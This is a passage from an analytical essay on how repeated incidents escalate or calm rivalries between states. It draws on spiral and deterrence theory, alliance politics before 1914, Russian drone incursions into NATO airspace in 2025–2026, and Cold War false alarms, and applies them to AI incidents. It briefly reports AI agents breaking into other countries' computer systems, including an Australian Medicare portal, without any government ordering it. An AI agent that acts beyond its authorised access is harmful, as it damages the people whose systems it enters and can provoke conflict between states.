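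Jervis nevertheless criticized the writers who had built theories of such spirals during the Cold War. He wrote that they assumed the Soviet Union acted mainly out of fear and offered little evidence for it. Supporters of deterrence feared instead that a mild response would convince an aggressor that it could go further. Jervis thought the two camps disagreed more about Soviet intentions than about how states behave, so the theory of spirals couldn't settle which policy was right.

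Data on past crises haven't settled it either. In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) estimated whether each action governments took in 475 crises tended to lengthen or shorten the crisis. In a spiral, threats and shows of force should prolong a crisis, while deterrence theory implies that some of them should help to end it. The data supported neither theory in its classic form, and the researchers think the effect of a move depends on circumstances that both theories leave out. Because the study covers only behaviour during crises, it is weaker evidence about AI incidents that fall short of one, but it gives little support to the claim that a firm response always calms a rival or always provokes it.

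Governments can also act on suspicions they think are probably wrong. Jervis thought states see others as more hostile than they are, partly because officials feel they are playing safe. He added that correcting this tendency might not serve states' interests, since trusting a hostile state could do far more harm than an unnecessary period of tension. If wrongly trusting a hostile rival is ten times as harmful as wrongly treating a peaceful one as an enemy, a government should take precautions once it puts the chance that the rival is hostile above about 9 per cent. The government in the first example was already well above that before any incident. This calculation tends to leave out the rival's reaction to the precautions.

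### Hardliners and the third insult

Members of a government disagree, and its position can change suddenly while each member's beliefs change slowly. Suppose five ministers start with beliefs in the rival's hostility of 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 per cent, and each supports a tough response once their own belief passes 50 per cent. With the likelihood ratio of two used earlier, two ministers support a tough response after the first incident, and the same two after the second. The third incident is no worse than the others, but it raises the middle minister's belief to 67 per cent, which gives the hardliners a majority among the same five ministers.

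John Vasquez argues in *The War Puzzle* that hardliners gain influence with each crisis. That influence concerns who gets listened to and promoted as well as how votes add up. An official who predicted another incident looks perceptive when it happens, while a colleague who accepted the first apology has to explain why the promised repairs did not work. Over time, cautious officials may keep quiet or lose their posts, leaving a more suspicious group to judge the next incident.

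If hardliners predict another incident because they believe a rival is hostile, a new incident can seem to confirm their explanation even when the rival is only careless. Jervis suggested a partial remedy: writing down in advance what evidence would count for and against a belief. Predicting that the next intrusion will hit a military target and that the rival will refuse to share logs would test hostility better than just predicting another intrusion, because a merely careless state would often not do both. He also recommended assigning someone to argue for the unpopular explanation, preferably a person who believes it. He acknowledged that both precautions take time and create friction inside a government.

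Leaders may also harden their response without changing their beliefs. A prime minister who has publicly accepted that two incidents were malfunctions takes a political risk by accepting a third, because opponents can call her gullible and voters may have lost patience. She may still privately think that the rival is careless. Kennedy's restraint over Cuba in 1962 was similarly limited, in that he did not retaliate when a U-2 was shot down but was prepared to strike if surveillance planes were attacked again.

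The sanctions are hard for the rival to understand. It caused three similar incidents and gave similar explanations each time, but the other government complained about the first two and imposed sanctions after the third. The rival's officials may not notice that the other government was losing patience. They are more likely to suspect that it wanted sanctions all along and was waiting for a pretext.

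It is uncertain how often hardliners gain power this way. McClelland's view was that officials learn to cope with repeated crises. This implies that experience can instead strengthen the moderates, particularly if an earlier act of restraint ended well. There is no record of cabinet debates about AI incidents between rivals, so we cannot tell which effect would be stronger.

### When harmless incidents make people relax

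Repeated incidents can make people less worried, sometimes for good reasons. In the first example, the government put the probability of an incident at 50 per cent if the rival was hostile and 25 per cent if it was peaceful. If it then learns that agents from friendly countries stray often, it may raise the figure for a peaceful rival to 40 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.25, and three incidents raise its belief that the rival is hostile from 20 per cent to 33 per cent instead of 67. The Australian and Hugging Face cases may have helped relations between rivals a little in this way, because they gave Chinese officials well-documented examples of American agents doing damage that no government ordered.

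People also relax for worse reasons, such as having come through a "near miss", risk researchers' term for an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. They tended to judge the near miss as a success, even though luck had prevented the failure. Dillon and Tinsley argue that people feel safer after near misses and then take more risks, although the calculated risk has not fallen.

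How the event is described can reverse this. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and across levels of expertise. In *Close encounters*, Robin Dillon thinks the description changes how bad people imagine the consequences would be, since their estimate of the event's likelihood seems to stay the same.

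False alarms don't always make people complacent, however. After Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dillon reports that they found none, and that the unnecessary evacuations for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

Experienced organisations can still miss warnings. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied American airlines, whose accidents had become so rare that near misses were one of the few things left to learn from. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved their safety after their own and competitors' accidents, but made changes after near misses only if there were obvious signs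 of major risk. Madsen worried that airlines were overlooking near misses that seemed benign.

Military warning systems have had the same problem. In 1979 a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and the screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and campaign group, the senior State Department adviser Marshal Shulman later said that such false alerts were not rare and that "There is a complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Chatham House, a London think tank, similarly argues that individuals prevented disaster in several nuclear close calls, often by disobeying procedure, yet many people credit deterrence for the absence of nuclear war since 1945.

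Most of this research concerns storms and machinery, which have no intentions, so it is better evidence of how people judge danger than of how they judge an enemy. Still, it suggests that two governments could draw opposite lessons from one incident. If an AI agent gets into a power company's network but doesn't cause a blackout, the developer's government may be reassured by the lack of damage and demand few changes, while the affected government may conclude that it narrowly avoided a disaster. Zakharova's comment that nothing irreparable had happened so far is an example of the first reaction. If the less worried government is also the one that has to fix the system, more incidents will follow, and the other government will find them harder to excuse.

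### How a state can reverse the slide

A peaceful state can try to prove its intentions to a rival, but words alone are not enough because a hostile state could say the same things. In the American political scientist Andrew Kydd's theory, the peaceful state can build trust by sending a costly signal, which is an act whose drawbacks a benign state can accept but a hostile one would find too great. Kydd treats trust as the probability one state gives to another being benign.

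*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents Kydd's model as a game in which two states each choose whether to cooperate. A benign state likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile state would rather exploit a partner that cooperates.

| What happens | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a cooperating partner | 1 | 2 |
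| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Its partner exploits it | −1 | −1 |

If the states play only once, a benign state should cooperate when its trust is above 50 per cent. With trust at 60 per cent, cooperating earns 0.8 on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1), while refusing earns 0.6. With trust at 33 per cent, cooperating earns 0 on average and refusing earns 0.33. In the first example of this section, trust falls to exactly 50 per cent after two incidents and to 33 per cent after three, so the third incident ends cooperation. But a careless rival can still be benign in Kydd's sense, because the term describes what a state wants. A government that allows for carelessness still has about 60 per cent trust after three incidents, so it should keep cooperating.

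Kydd's way out is to play a smaller round before the important one. Suppose benign states cooperate in that round and hostile ones do not. A hostile state that pretends to be benign gives up a gain now in return for a chance to exploit its partner later. If the opening round matters too little, the sacrifice is trivial and hostile states will pretend. If it matters too much, even benign states won't dare to cooperate. With *t* for trust and the later round's importance set at 1, the payoffs in the table imply that cooperation in the opening round identifies a benign state if the round's importance lies between

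2*t* and 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*), for trust below 50 per cent.

After three incidents, when trust is at 33 per cent, the opening round should matter between 0.67 and 2 times as much as the later one. After a fourth, when trust is at 20 per cent, the range is 0.4 to 0.67. More incidents therefore limit a peaceful state to smaller gestures and leave it less room for error, but the range never disappears. Kydd concluded that peaceful states can always reassure each other, however mistrustful they are at the start.

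In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking the West for anything in return. A government that planned to attack Western Europe would have seriously hurt its own plans by making such a cut. States can also reassure rivals by forgoing easy chances to expand, buying weapons that are mainly useful for defence, or joining institutions that restrict them. After a series of AI incidents, a government might pull its autonomous drones back from a disputed border. Even reporting a malfunction early could serve as a signal if it revealed something the government would rather have hidden.

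Offensive realists, who hold that states can never be confident about each other's intentions, doubt that such signals exist in practice. They argue that if a gesture is safe enough for a frightened state to make, a deceitful state could also make it without giving up much. Kydd answers this objection mathematically for fully rational states, but real officials might still ignore a signal that ought to convince them.

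Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates at Purdue University in the United States. A computer paired the players at random, assigned each a benign or hostile role and told them how likely their partner was to be benign. They played for small sums. The results went in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first round's stakes had been moderate, and players trusted a cooperative partner more if cooperation had been riskier.

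The effects were much weaker than the theory implies. Even in the best conditions, with high starting trust, only 54 per cent of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. With starting trust at one-third, the level reached after three incidents in the example above, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at moderate stakes. Many players were more pessimistic than the evidence justified and earned less as a result. In one high-trust condition, players who cooperated first earned an average of $0.91, while those who refused earned $0.65. Experienced officials might read signals better than students, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge, but they have far more to lose than a few dollars. The experiment suggests that reassuring a rival is easier after the first incident than after the third.

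The game also assumes that players always do what they choose to do, but AI systems can malfunction. A benign state could sincerely promise to keep its agents out of a rival's networks, then break the promise because they malfunctioned. To the rival, this would look like a hostile state revealing its intentions. Such a promise is therefore a risky opening gesture for a state whose systems have already gone wrong three times. Pulling drones back to bases out of range of the border is safer, since a software fault is less likely to undo it.

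Even a convincing signal of good intentions would not remove the risk of further incidents. In the example with three kinds of rival, suppose that a signal rules out hostility completely after three incidents. The government is then almost certain that its rival is careless, and it should still put the chance of another incident the following month at about 50 per cent.

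## How repeated crises harden alliances

A government that expects more incidents from a rival will want to know whether its allies would help if an incident led to fighting. Its allies worry about being drawn into a war over another country's drone. Europe between 1905 and 1913 is the best-studied example of how these two concerns change over a series of crises. Because the series ended in a world war, it is easy to interpret every crisis as a step toward war.

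### Snyder's alliance dilemma

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Glenn Snyder (1984) based his theory on two fears that states have about their allies. They fear abandonment, where an ally changes sides or fails to help when needed, and entrapment, where an ally drags them into a war over interests they don't share. A firm promise of support makes abandonment less likely, because the ally has less reason to look for another partner, but it makes entrapment more likely, because an ally that is sure of support may take more risks.

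Each state also has to choose between firmness and conciliation towards its opponent. An offer to the opponent may alarm the ally, and a firm promise to the ally may provoke the opponent.

A crisis usually pushes governments to make firmer promises to their allies. It raises tension, which Snyder defines roughly as the perceived likelihood of war in the near future. Allies then become more valuable, particularly if a war would begin too quickly for anyone to form an alliance once it began, as Snyder thinks was the case in Europe from about 1870. In what Snyder calls an insecurity spiral, the opponent sees the other alliance tightening and turns to its own allies, so both sides are less secure when the next crisis comes.

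The push can also go the other way, as some made-up figures show. Suppose a war would do a state 100 units of harm if it fought alone and 40 if its ally helped, and a firm promise raises the chance of that help from 50 to 90 per cent. The promise then cuts the expected harm by 24 units (0.4 × 60) for each war the state might otherwise have fought alone. But it also adds some chance that the state will be dragged into its ally's war, which would do it 40 units of harm.

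| Situation | Chance of being attacked | Added chance of entrapment | Benefit of promise | Cost of promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Crisis that threatens both allies | 10% | 4% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Crisis over the ally's own quarrel | 4% | 8% | 1.0 | 3.2 |

A state with these figures would keep its promise to an ally vague in calm times, make it firmer when a crisis threatened them both, and back away from it if the crisis concerned only the ally's own dispute.

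The partner that needs the other more makes the promise. According to Snyder, France tightened its alliance with Russia before 1914 by promising more itself, because it needed Russia more than Russia needed France. In his account, France got a firmer commitment from Britain because it had the stronger bargaining position in that relationship.

Snyder drew the theory from the period it explains. According to a library summary, his later book, *Alliance politics*, illustrates the argument with 22 episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914. These illustrations are weaker evidence than a test on new cases would be.

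### Morocco and Bosnia, 1905 to 1909

In 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial disputes, and Britain accepted Morocco as a French sphere of influence. Germany demanded rights of its own there in 1905, while France's ally Russia was losing a war against Japan. German leaders hoped to show Britain that France was a poor partner, according to 1914-1918-online's *Arms race prior to 1914 armament policy*.

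The plan backfired, and British and French army staffs began talks on sending a British force across the Channel. In 1905 the British army held its first war game in which it helped defend France, and the Admiralty drew up its first operational plans for war with Germany, based on a distant blockade. The army planners settled on a force of 100,000 to 120,000 men, according to Günther Kronenbitter's survey of alliances for 1914-1918-online. The plans bound neither government, and the British cabinet learned of them only in 1912.

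The crisis had little effect on the size of armies. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, finds little beyond a short burst of re-equipment in France and Germany. The German army grew by 2 per cent, from 609,758 men in 1905 to 622,483 in 1910, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Strength of the German Army (1890–1914)*.

The next crisis began in October 1908, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, a formerly Turkish province that Serbia also wanted. Serbia mobilised and appealed to Russia. Germany backed Austria-Hungary. Russia was still weak after its defeat by Japan and gave way in 1909.

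Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary changed more than its army did. Under their 1879 treaty, Germany had to help only if Russia attacked. Bismarck had insisted that a Russian attack would count as unprovoked only if Vienna had first cleared its own actions with Berlin. On 1 January 1909 Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, began writing to his German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke. He asked what Germany would do if Austria-Hungary fought Serbia and Russia joined in. In History Learning Site's translation, Moltke replied that Germany would mobilise its entire army as soon as Russia mobilised. Conrad pressed further and secured an understanding that the alliance should apply even if Germany or Austria-Hungary were the aggressor. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, calls this a decisive moment.

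It is less clear how firmly the letters bound the two governments. Ministers and both emperors saw them, but *Moltke-Conrad* (1966), a study of the correspondence, questions whether the politicians paid much attention to texts that ranged from tedious technicalities to fantasy. Practical cooperation also fell well short of what was promised. According to Rauchensteiner, Vienna knew less about how German troops would be organised for war than about the armies of its likely enemies.

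Russia responded to its humiliation by rearming. In 1910 it reorganised its army so that it could mobilise faster. Stevenson thinks this reform is the strongest candidate for the start of the arms race on land, although Russia wanted a generally more efficient army and did not aim the reform specifically at Germany and Austria-Hungary. Good harvests after 1909 helped pay for rearmament, so the humiliation does not fully explain it.

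### Agadir and the Balkan Wars, 1911 to 1913

In July 1911 a German gunboat anchored at the Moroccan port of Agadir, setting off a war scare that lasted until October. Britain and France had begun coordinating their armies in 1905, and after the scare they coordinated their navies too. Under a naval agreement of 1912, Britain would guard the North Sea and the Channel while France concentrated on the Mediterranean. This would leave France's northern coast badly exposed if Britain stayed out of a war, so the agreement put pressure on Britain to defend France, although it had never formally committed to do so.

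Germany concluded that its expensive navy had been of little use for applying pressure. In the winter of 1911–12 it gave the army priority, and parliament passed a new army law in May 1912. According to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial*, a popular history series, the law raised the army's target from about 515,000 men by 1915–16 to 544,211 from that October, not counting non-commissioned officers and one-year volunteers. France passed no comparable law that year. Russia replaced its defensive war plan in 1912 with one for immediately invading both Germany and Austria-Hungary, and its staff talks with France intensified.

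In October 1912 Serbia, Montenegro, Greece and Bulgaria attacked Turkey. Serbia's gains alarmed Austria-Hungary, and Hungarian politicians dropped their resistance to a larger army. In November Moltke, the German chief of staff, told his Austro-Hungarian counterpart that Austria-Hungary could count absolutely on German support if Russia threatened it. Russia kept about 350,000 conscripts in uniform after their service should have ended. By early 1913, Stevenson calculates, European armies had nearly 750,000 more men under arms than in a normal peacetime year.

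The crisis also encouraged Germany to introduce a second, much bigger army law, which cost 895 million marks initially and 184 million a year after that, according to Mental Floss' *The Arms Race Shifts into High Gear*. France responded by extending military service from two years back to three. It was planning this response before Germany's bill became law, and The Spectator (1913) described the plans on 22 February. The French Senate approved the longer service on 7 August, adding about 170,000 men, according to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial France Passes Three Year Service Law*.

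| Army law | Strength before | Strength after | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1912 | 626,489 (1911) | 655,714 (1912) | Includes non-commissioned officers and one-year volunteers |
| Germany, 1913 | 790,000 (1913) | 890,000 (1914) | Also includes auxiliaries |
| France, 1913 | About 657,000 | 827,000 (planned for 1914) | Includes auxiliaries |

The first two rows use different counting methods, so most of the apparent jump between 1912 and 1913 is not real growth. The official German series, which avoids this problem, shows 800,646 men in 1914, up 29 per cent since 1910, after a rise of 2 per cent in the previous five years.

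Russia followed with a four-year expansion programme, although Stevenson thinks it was less directly linked to the Balkans. In December 1913 France and Russia also agreed to build railways that would let Russia move its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18.

In this series, states made promises and held staff talks well before they built large armies. By 1910, two serious crises had produced almost no increase in troop numbers, but the commitments that would matter in 1914 were already taking shape.

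### Restraint, détente and the dispute over 1914

Allies also held each other back, and Kronenbitter gives three examples. Austria-Hungary's stance in the first Moroccan crisis restrained Germany. Russia backed down over Bosnia in 1909 after Britain and France signalled that they would not support it. In the winter of 1912–13, only weeks after Moltke's assurance, Germany disapproved of Austria-Hungary's risky course and would not follow it into a confrontation with Russia. All three fit Snyder's theory, since each concerned a quarrel that mattered more to one ally than to the other.

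But restraint in one crisis could make an ally more demanding in the next. Austro-Hungarian leaders felt that Germany had failed to support them in the Balkan crisis of 1912–13. After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, they secured German approval in advance and tried to ensure that Berlin could not withdraw it. When Germany asked for more flexibility at the end of July, they feared a repeat of 1912. The Balkan crisis therefore looks much less reassuring as part of a series than it does alone, when it suggests that the alliance kept the peace.

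Some ties weakened. Italy renewed its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary in December 1912, but it had been in a naval race with Austria-Hungary and stayed neutral in 1914. Romania drifted away from the same alliance after the Second Balkan War. The crises brought Germany and Austria-Hungary closer partly because their other partners had become unreliable.

Relations between Britain and Germany improved after 1912. The great powers met in London to contain the Balkan Wars, and the naval race slowed as German shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 per cent after 1911. The improvement was limited, as the title of the historian R. J. Crampton's 1979 book, *The Hollow Detente*, suggests. In 1912, talks on slowing naval construction failed because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. Snyder writes that Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, understood Germany's fear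 of encirclement but could do little about it because he was afraid of losing Russia and France.

Historians still disagree about how much this explains the outbreak of war in 1914. Stevenson regards the arms race as a necessary but not sufficient condition for the war. By 1914 German generals expected their position to get worse every year, while French and Russian leaders felt strong enough to risk a war they would have avoided five years earlier. Fritz Fischer put far more weight on German aims. If Germany wanted a war, the hardening of alliances on the other side was partly a sensible reaction to a real threat. Kronenbitter thinks the alliances themselves were compatible with peace, and blames their combination with an increasingly military view of security.

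Stevenson's comparison with an earlier arms race suggests that the series of crises did not have to end in war. The continental powers also built up their armies competitively between 1887 and 1893, and the result was a fairly stable balance at a higher level of armament. Russia's recovery after 1909 would also have alarmed Berlin and Vienna even without the crises over Agadir and the Balkans. The sequence from crisis to commitment is well documented, but nobody can say how much each crisis added to the chance of war.

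### Drones over NATO territory since 2025

NATO works differently from the alliances of 1914. Writing in the 1980s, Snyder thought its members had less reason to fear abandonment because the United States had its own strong interest in containing the Soviet Union. European members still depend on the United States much more than it depends on them. A current series of incidents shows how such an alliance responds when its members are unsure whether a rival means harm.

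On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026) reports that allied jets shot down four of them, the first time they had done so over Poland. Poland invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which members consult when one feels threatened. Ten days later, three Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace.

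Violations of NATO airspace attributed to Russia rose from four in 2022 to five in 2023, six in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 25 by 20 November 2026, according to a count by Frederic Lemieux of Georgetown University reported in EuroZprávy.cz's *Situace v Evropě se dramaticky vyostřila* (2026). The consequences also got worse. On 29 May 2026 a drone hit an apartment building in the Romanian city of Galați and injured two people, the first civilians hurt on NATO territory in such an incursion. On 30 July a cruise missile flew about 100 km into Poland and exploded in a field.

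NATO first responded by sending more fighter aircraft and other existing equipment to its eastern members, in an operation called Eastern Sentry. The European Union began planning a network of radars, jammers and interceptors known as the "drone wall", and Poland and the Baltic states started projects of their own. One reason for the new spending is the high cost of shooting down drones with existing weapons. When an F-16 fires a Sidewinder at a Shahed drone, the missile costs $400,000 and the drone $35,000, not counting the cost of flying the plane.

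Governments also became more willing to shoot down drones. A NATO jet brought down a drone over Estonia for the first time on 19 May 2026, and Romania shot down its first on 24 July, two months after Galați. Also in July, the allies agreed an air defence plan that partly shifts NATO from policing its airspace to actively defending it. Antena 3's *Suntem cam la limită*, citing Politico, reports that in September they set up a task force with guidance on how members should jointly attribute incidents and coordinate economic pressure on Russia. Joint attribution matters because allies are unlikely to agree on a response if they disagree about what happened.

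Polish and American leaders disagreed again within weeks. On 20 November three objects fell in eastern Poland, and Polish prosecutors later identified them all as Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles (Ion, 2026, *O nouă incursiune rusească în spațiul aerian al NATO*). The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, called the incident a provocation. At around the same time, President Trump said that Russian drones and missiles had landed in Poland "by mistake", as quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Russian unmanned aerial vehicle violates Polish airspace days after missile incursion*. A few days later, Polish forces had permission to shoot down another intruder but let it turn back because the wreckage might have caused damage.

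Poland asked its allies for F-35 fighters and proposed shooting down drones and missiles over Ukraine before they reached NATO territory. NATO agreed to send one surveillance aircraft. Diplomats told Politico that stocks were short and that governments did not want to put their equipment under NATO command. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said there was no consensus on firing over Ukraine. Romania had asked for equipment in October and was still waiting.

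This is close to Snyder's dilemma. Poland and Romania want proof that their allies will not abandon them, while allies farther away may hesitate to fire over Ukraine because doing so could draw them into the war. But a shortage of missiles would cause some of the same reluctance even without that fear. After more than a year of incidents, NATO had changed its rules and plans considerably, but individual members were much slower to hand over scarce weapons.

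### Whether the incursions are deliberate

Lemieux argues that the incidents, once random spillover from the war, have become sustained pressure aimed at NATO. Officials in NATO countries suspect that some were deliberate and others were mistakes or the result of damage from Ukrainian air defences. Defence24's *Romania battles drones. Is it doing better than Poland?* (2026) treats the Romanian incidents before 2026 as accidents and some later ones as possible tests. In February 2026, for example, a drone spent 20 minutes in Romanian airspace and then flew back to Ukraine.

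The rising count is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. Romania, which lies just across the Danube from several Ukrainian ports, accounts for 20 of Lemieux's 25 cases in 2026. According to Romanian defence ministry figures reported in Vesti.bg's *Руски дронове над НАТО* (2026), Russia carried out 28 attacks near the border in 2025, and Romania recorded nine incursions. In 2026 there were 123 attacks and 39 incursions. Both years had about 32 incursions for every 100 attacks, so drones strayed into Romania more often because Russia attacked the area more often.

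The ministry's figures do not clear Russia of blame. A government that keeps attacking ports beside a NATO border, knowing that roughly one drone will cross it for every three attacks, is at least careless. A few deliberate flights could also go unnoticed among many accidental ones. The calculation covers only Romania, so it does not explain the fighters over Estonia or the cruise missiles that flew deep into Poland. Counts also differ between sources, with the Kyiv Independent reporting more than 40 incursions into Romania in the first half of 2026 alone.

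Some of the drones that crossed into NATO countries were Ukrainian. In May 2026 several entered the Baltic states after attacks on Russian energy sites. Kyiv apologised and said that Russian jamming had diverted them. Moscow accused the Baltic governments of letting Ukraine use their airspace, which they denied. Lithuania said that Belarus, a hostile neighbour and close ally of Russia, had warned it about some of the approaching drones.

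The clearest suggestion of AI involvement concerns these Ukrainian drones. Experts told the BBC that jamming may have affected some of them and that errors in AI-based systems may have caused others to miss their targets, according to Mediafax's *Atacurile cu drone creează tensiuni în Țările Baltice*. Nobody has publicly confirmed this for a particular drone. The Russian incursions are therefore evidence of how an alliance handles repeated, ambiguous incidents with uncrewed machines rather than AI failures. If the experts are right about the Ukrainian drones, though, a partner's AI malfunction has already given Russia grounds to accuse three NATO members of taking part in an attack.

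### Whether AI has drawn allies closer

The United States and its allies were cooperating on military AI before AI agents broke into other people's computers in the incidents of 2025 and 2026. In April 2023 the United States, Britain and Australia tested AI-enabled drones and ground vehicles together under AUKUS, their defence technology partnership, and exchanged AI models during the trial. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven targeting and data system from Palantir for its own headquarters. These steps cannot have been a response to the later incidents, but they are consistent with competition against China and Russia bringing allies together.

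Those break-ins may have had the opposite effect where an ally's company was responsible, as the friction over Australia's Medicare portal suggests. In Snyder's terms, an incident strengthens an alliance if it makes members feel they need each other against a common opponent. A break-in at an Australian system by an American company's agent does not make Australia feel that need, and may even make it warier of depending on American technology, without making China look any less threatening.

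*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge, and argues that AI capabilities tested in battle are spreading. The paper draws on published research and case studies, and does not measure how much AI knowledge the four states exchange or whether AI brought them together. The war in Ukraine is a more obvious cause of their cooperation. Russia was using Iranian-designed Shahed drones there well before the AI incidents of 2025, and it signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea in 2024.

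China, Russia, Iran and North Korea also do not form one alliance. North Korea has defence treaties with both China and Russia, but China has no such treaty with Russia or Iran, and the treaty that Russia and Iran signed in 2025 does not oblige either to fight for the other. Countries can trade drone designs and battlefield data without much risk of being drawn into each other's wars, so this kind of cooperation is easier to start and to abandon than a firm alliance.

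Kempkey and colleagues see a greater danger in wars between smaller states with powerful backers. They note that India and Pakistan now have great-power patrons on opposing sides for the first time. In past proxy wars, patrons often had hours to decide, could deny their involvement and could hold back the states or groups they supported. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions may limit that freedom, although Kempkey and colleagues note that AI could also help governments manage crises. Germany had time to restrain Austria-Hungary in the winter of 1912–13, but a patron whose ally's drones return fire automatically may learn of the incident only after the second exchange.

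## Repeated crises between nuclear-armed rivals

Europe's series of crises ended in a general war in 1914, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought one, despite repeated crises over more than 30 years. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a limited war the next year. They have had at least five serious crises since 2001, none of which led to a general war.

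The absence of general war in past crises between nuclear-armed rivals is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of ten crises carried a 10 per cent risk of general war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would still be about one in three (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Leaders could have avoided war through either luck or care, so their actions during each crisis are more informative than its outcome.

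### Berlin and Cuba, 1958 to 1962

In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the United States, Britain and France six months to withdraw their troops from West Berlin. He let the deadline pass, then renewed the demand in June 1961. He wanted to stop East Germans fleeing through the city and feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, but American leaders saw the demand as a test of whether they would defend their allies. President Kennedy asked Congress for $3.25 billion in extra military spending, and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests. That August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, which stopped the refugees without forcing out the Western troops. In October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie for about 16 hours, until the two leaders used a private channel to arrange a gradual withdrawal.

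The Berlin crisis may have helped cause the next one. In October 1961 the Pentagon publicly described how far American nuclear forces exceeded Soviet ones, and many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to close that gap. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. The most dangerous day was 27 October, when several incidents happened within hours:

- Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's authorisation.
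- Another U-2, collecting air samples near the North Pole, lost its way and flew over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles.
- Gunners in Cuba fired at low-flying American reconnaissance planes.
- American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

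One officer on B-59 later said the captain had ordered the crew to ready the torpedo before others calmed him down. That account depends mainly on a single witness, and other Soviet submariners have disputed it. Washington had told Moscow in advance what the practice charges meant, but Soviet submarine captains said afterwards the message never reached them.

After these incidents, both leaders seem to have worried that they were losing control of their own forces, although either government could have seen the incidents as the start of an attack. The next day Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the stray U-2 could easily have passed for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied within hours, expressing regret and explaining that the pilot had made a navigational error. Khrushchev knew that his own officers had just fired without orders, which probably made Kennedy's explanation easier to believe.

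Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. Because the assurance about Turkey stayed secret, he appeared to have lost. On Leng's account, the loser of one crisis should bargain harder in the next. The Soviet Union did build up its arsenal, from a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 to more than 1,000 by 1970, although it had planned some of that growth before the crisis. But Khrushchev did not issue another ultimatum over Berlin, and in 1963 the two governments set up a hotline and agreed to limit nuclear tests. The crisis made both governments more cautious in confrontations but did not slow the arms race.

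### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

By the late 1970s American warning systems could raise the alarm when the Soviet Union had done nothing. On 3 October 1979 Colonel William Odom, who worked for President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm, but it had left him wondering how to use the remaining "four or five minutes", according to *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) from the National Security Archive, an American research institute that collects declassified documents.

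On 9 November, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would have directed a nuclear war, without the president on board. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (Burr, 2012) cites declassified records that point to test software that "inexplicably" reached the live display, a failure that engineers could not reproduce exactly. The usual account is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake.

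Accounts of the alarm conflict. Officers at NORAD told a senator that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false, but the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. In a well-known story, Brzezinski was told of 2,200 missiles and was a minute away from phoning Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Burr dates this story to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

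In June 1980 a NORAD computer that normally reported "000" missiles began replacing zeros with twos, so screens showed two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, though NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Officers reacted less strongly with practice. No fighters took off this time, and when almost identical data appeared three days later, the president's command aircraft stayed where it was, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). This gives some support to McClelland's view that governments learn to cope.

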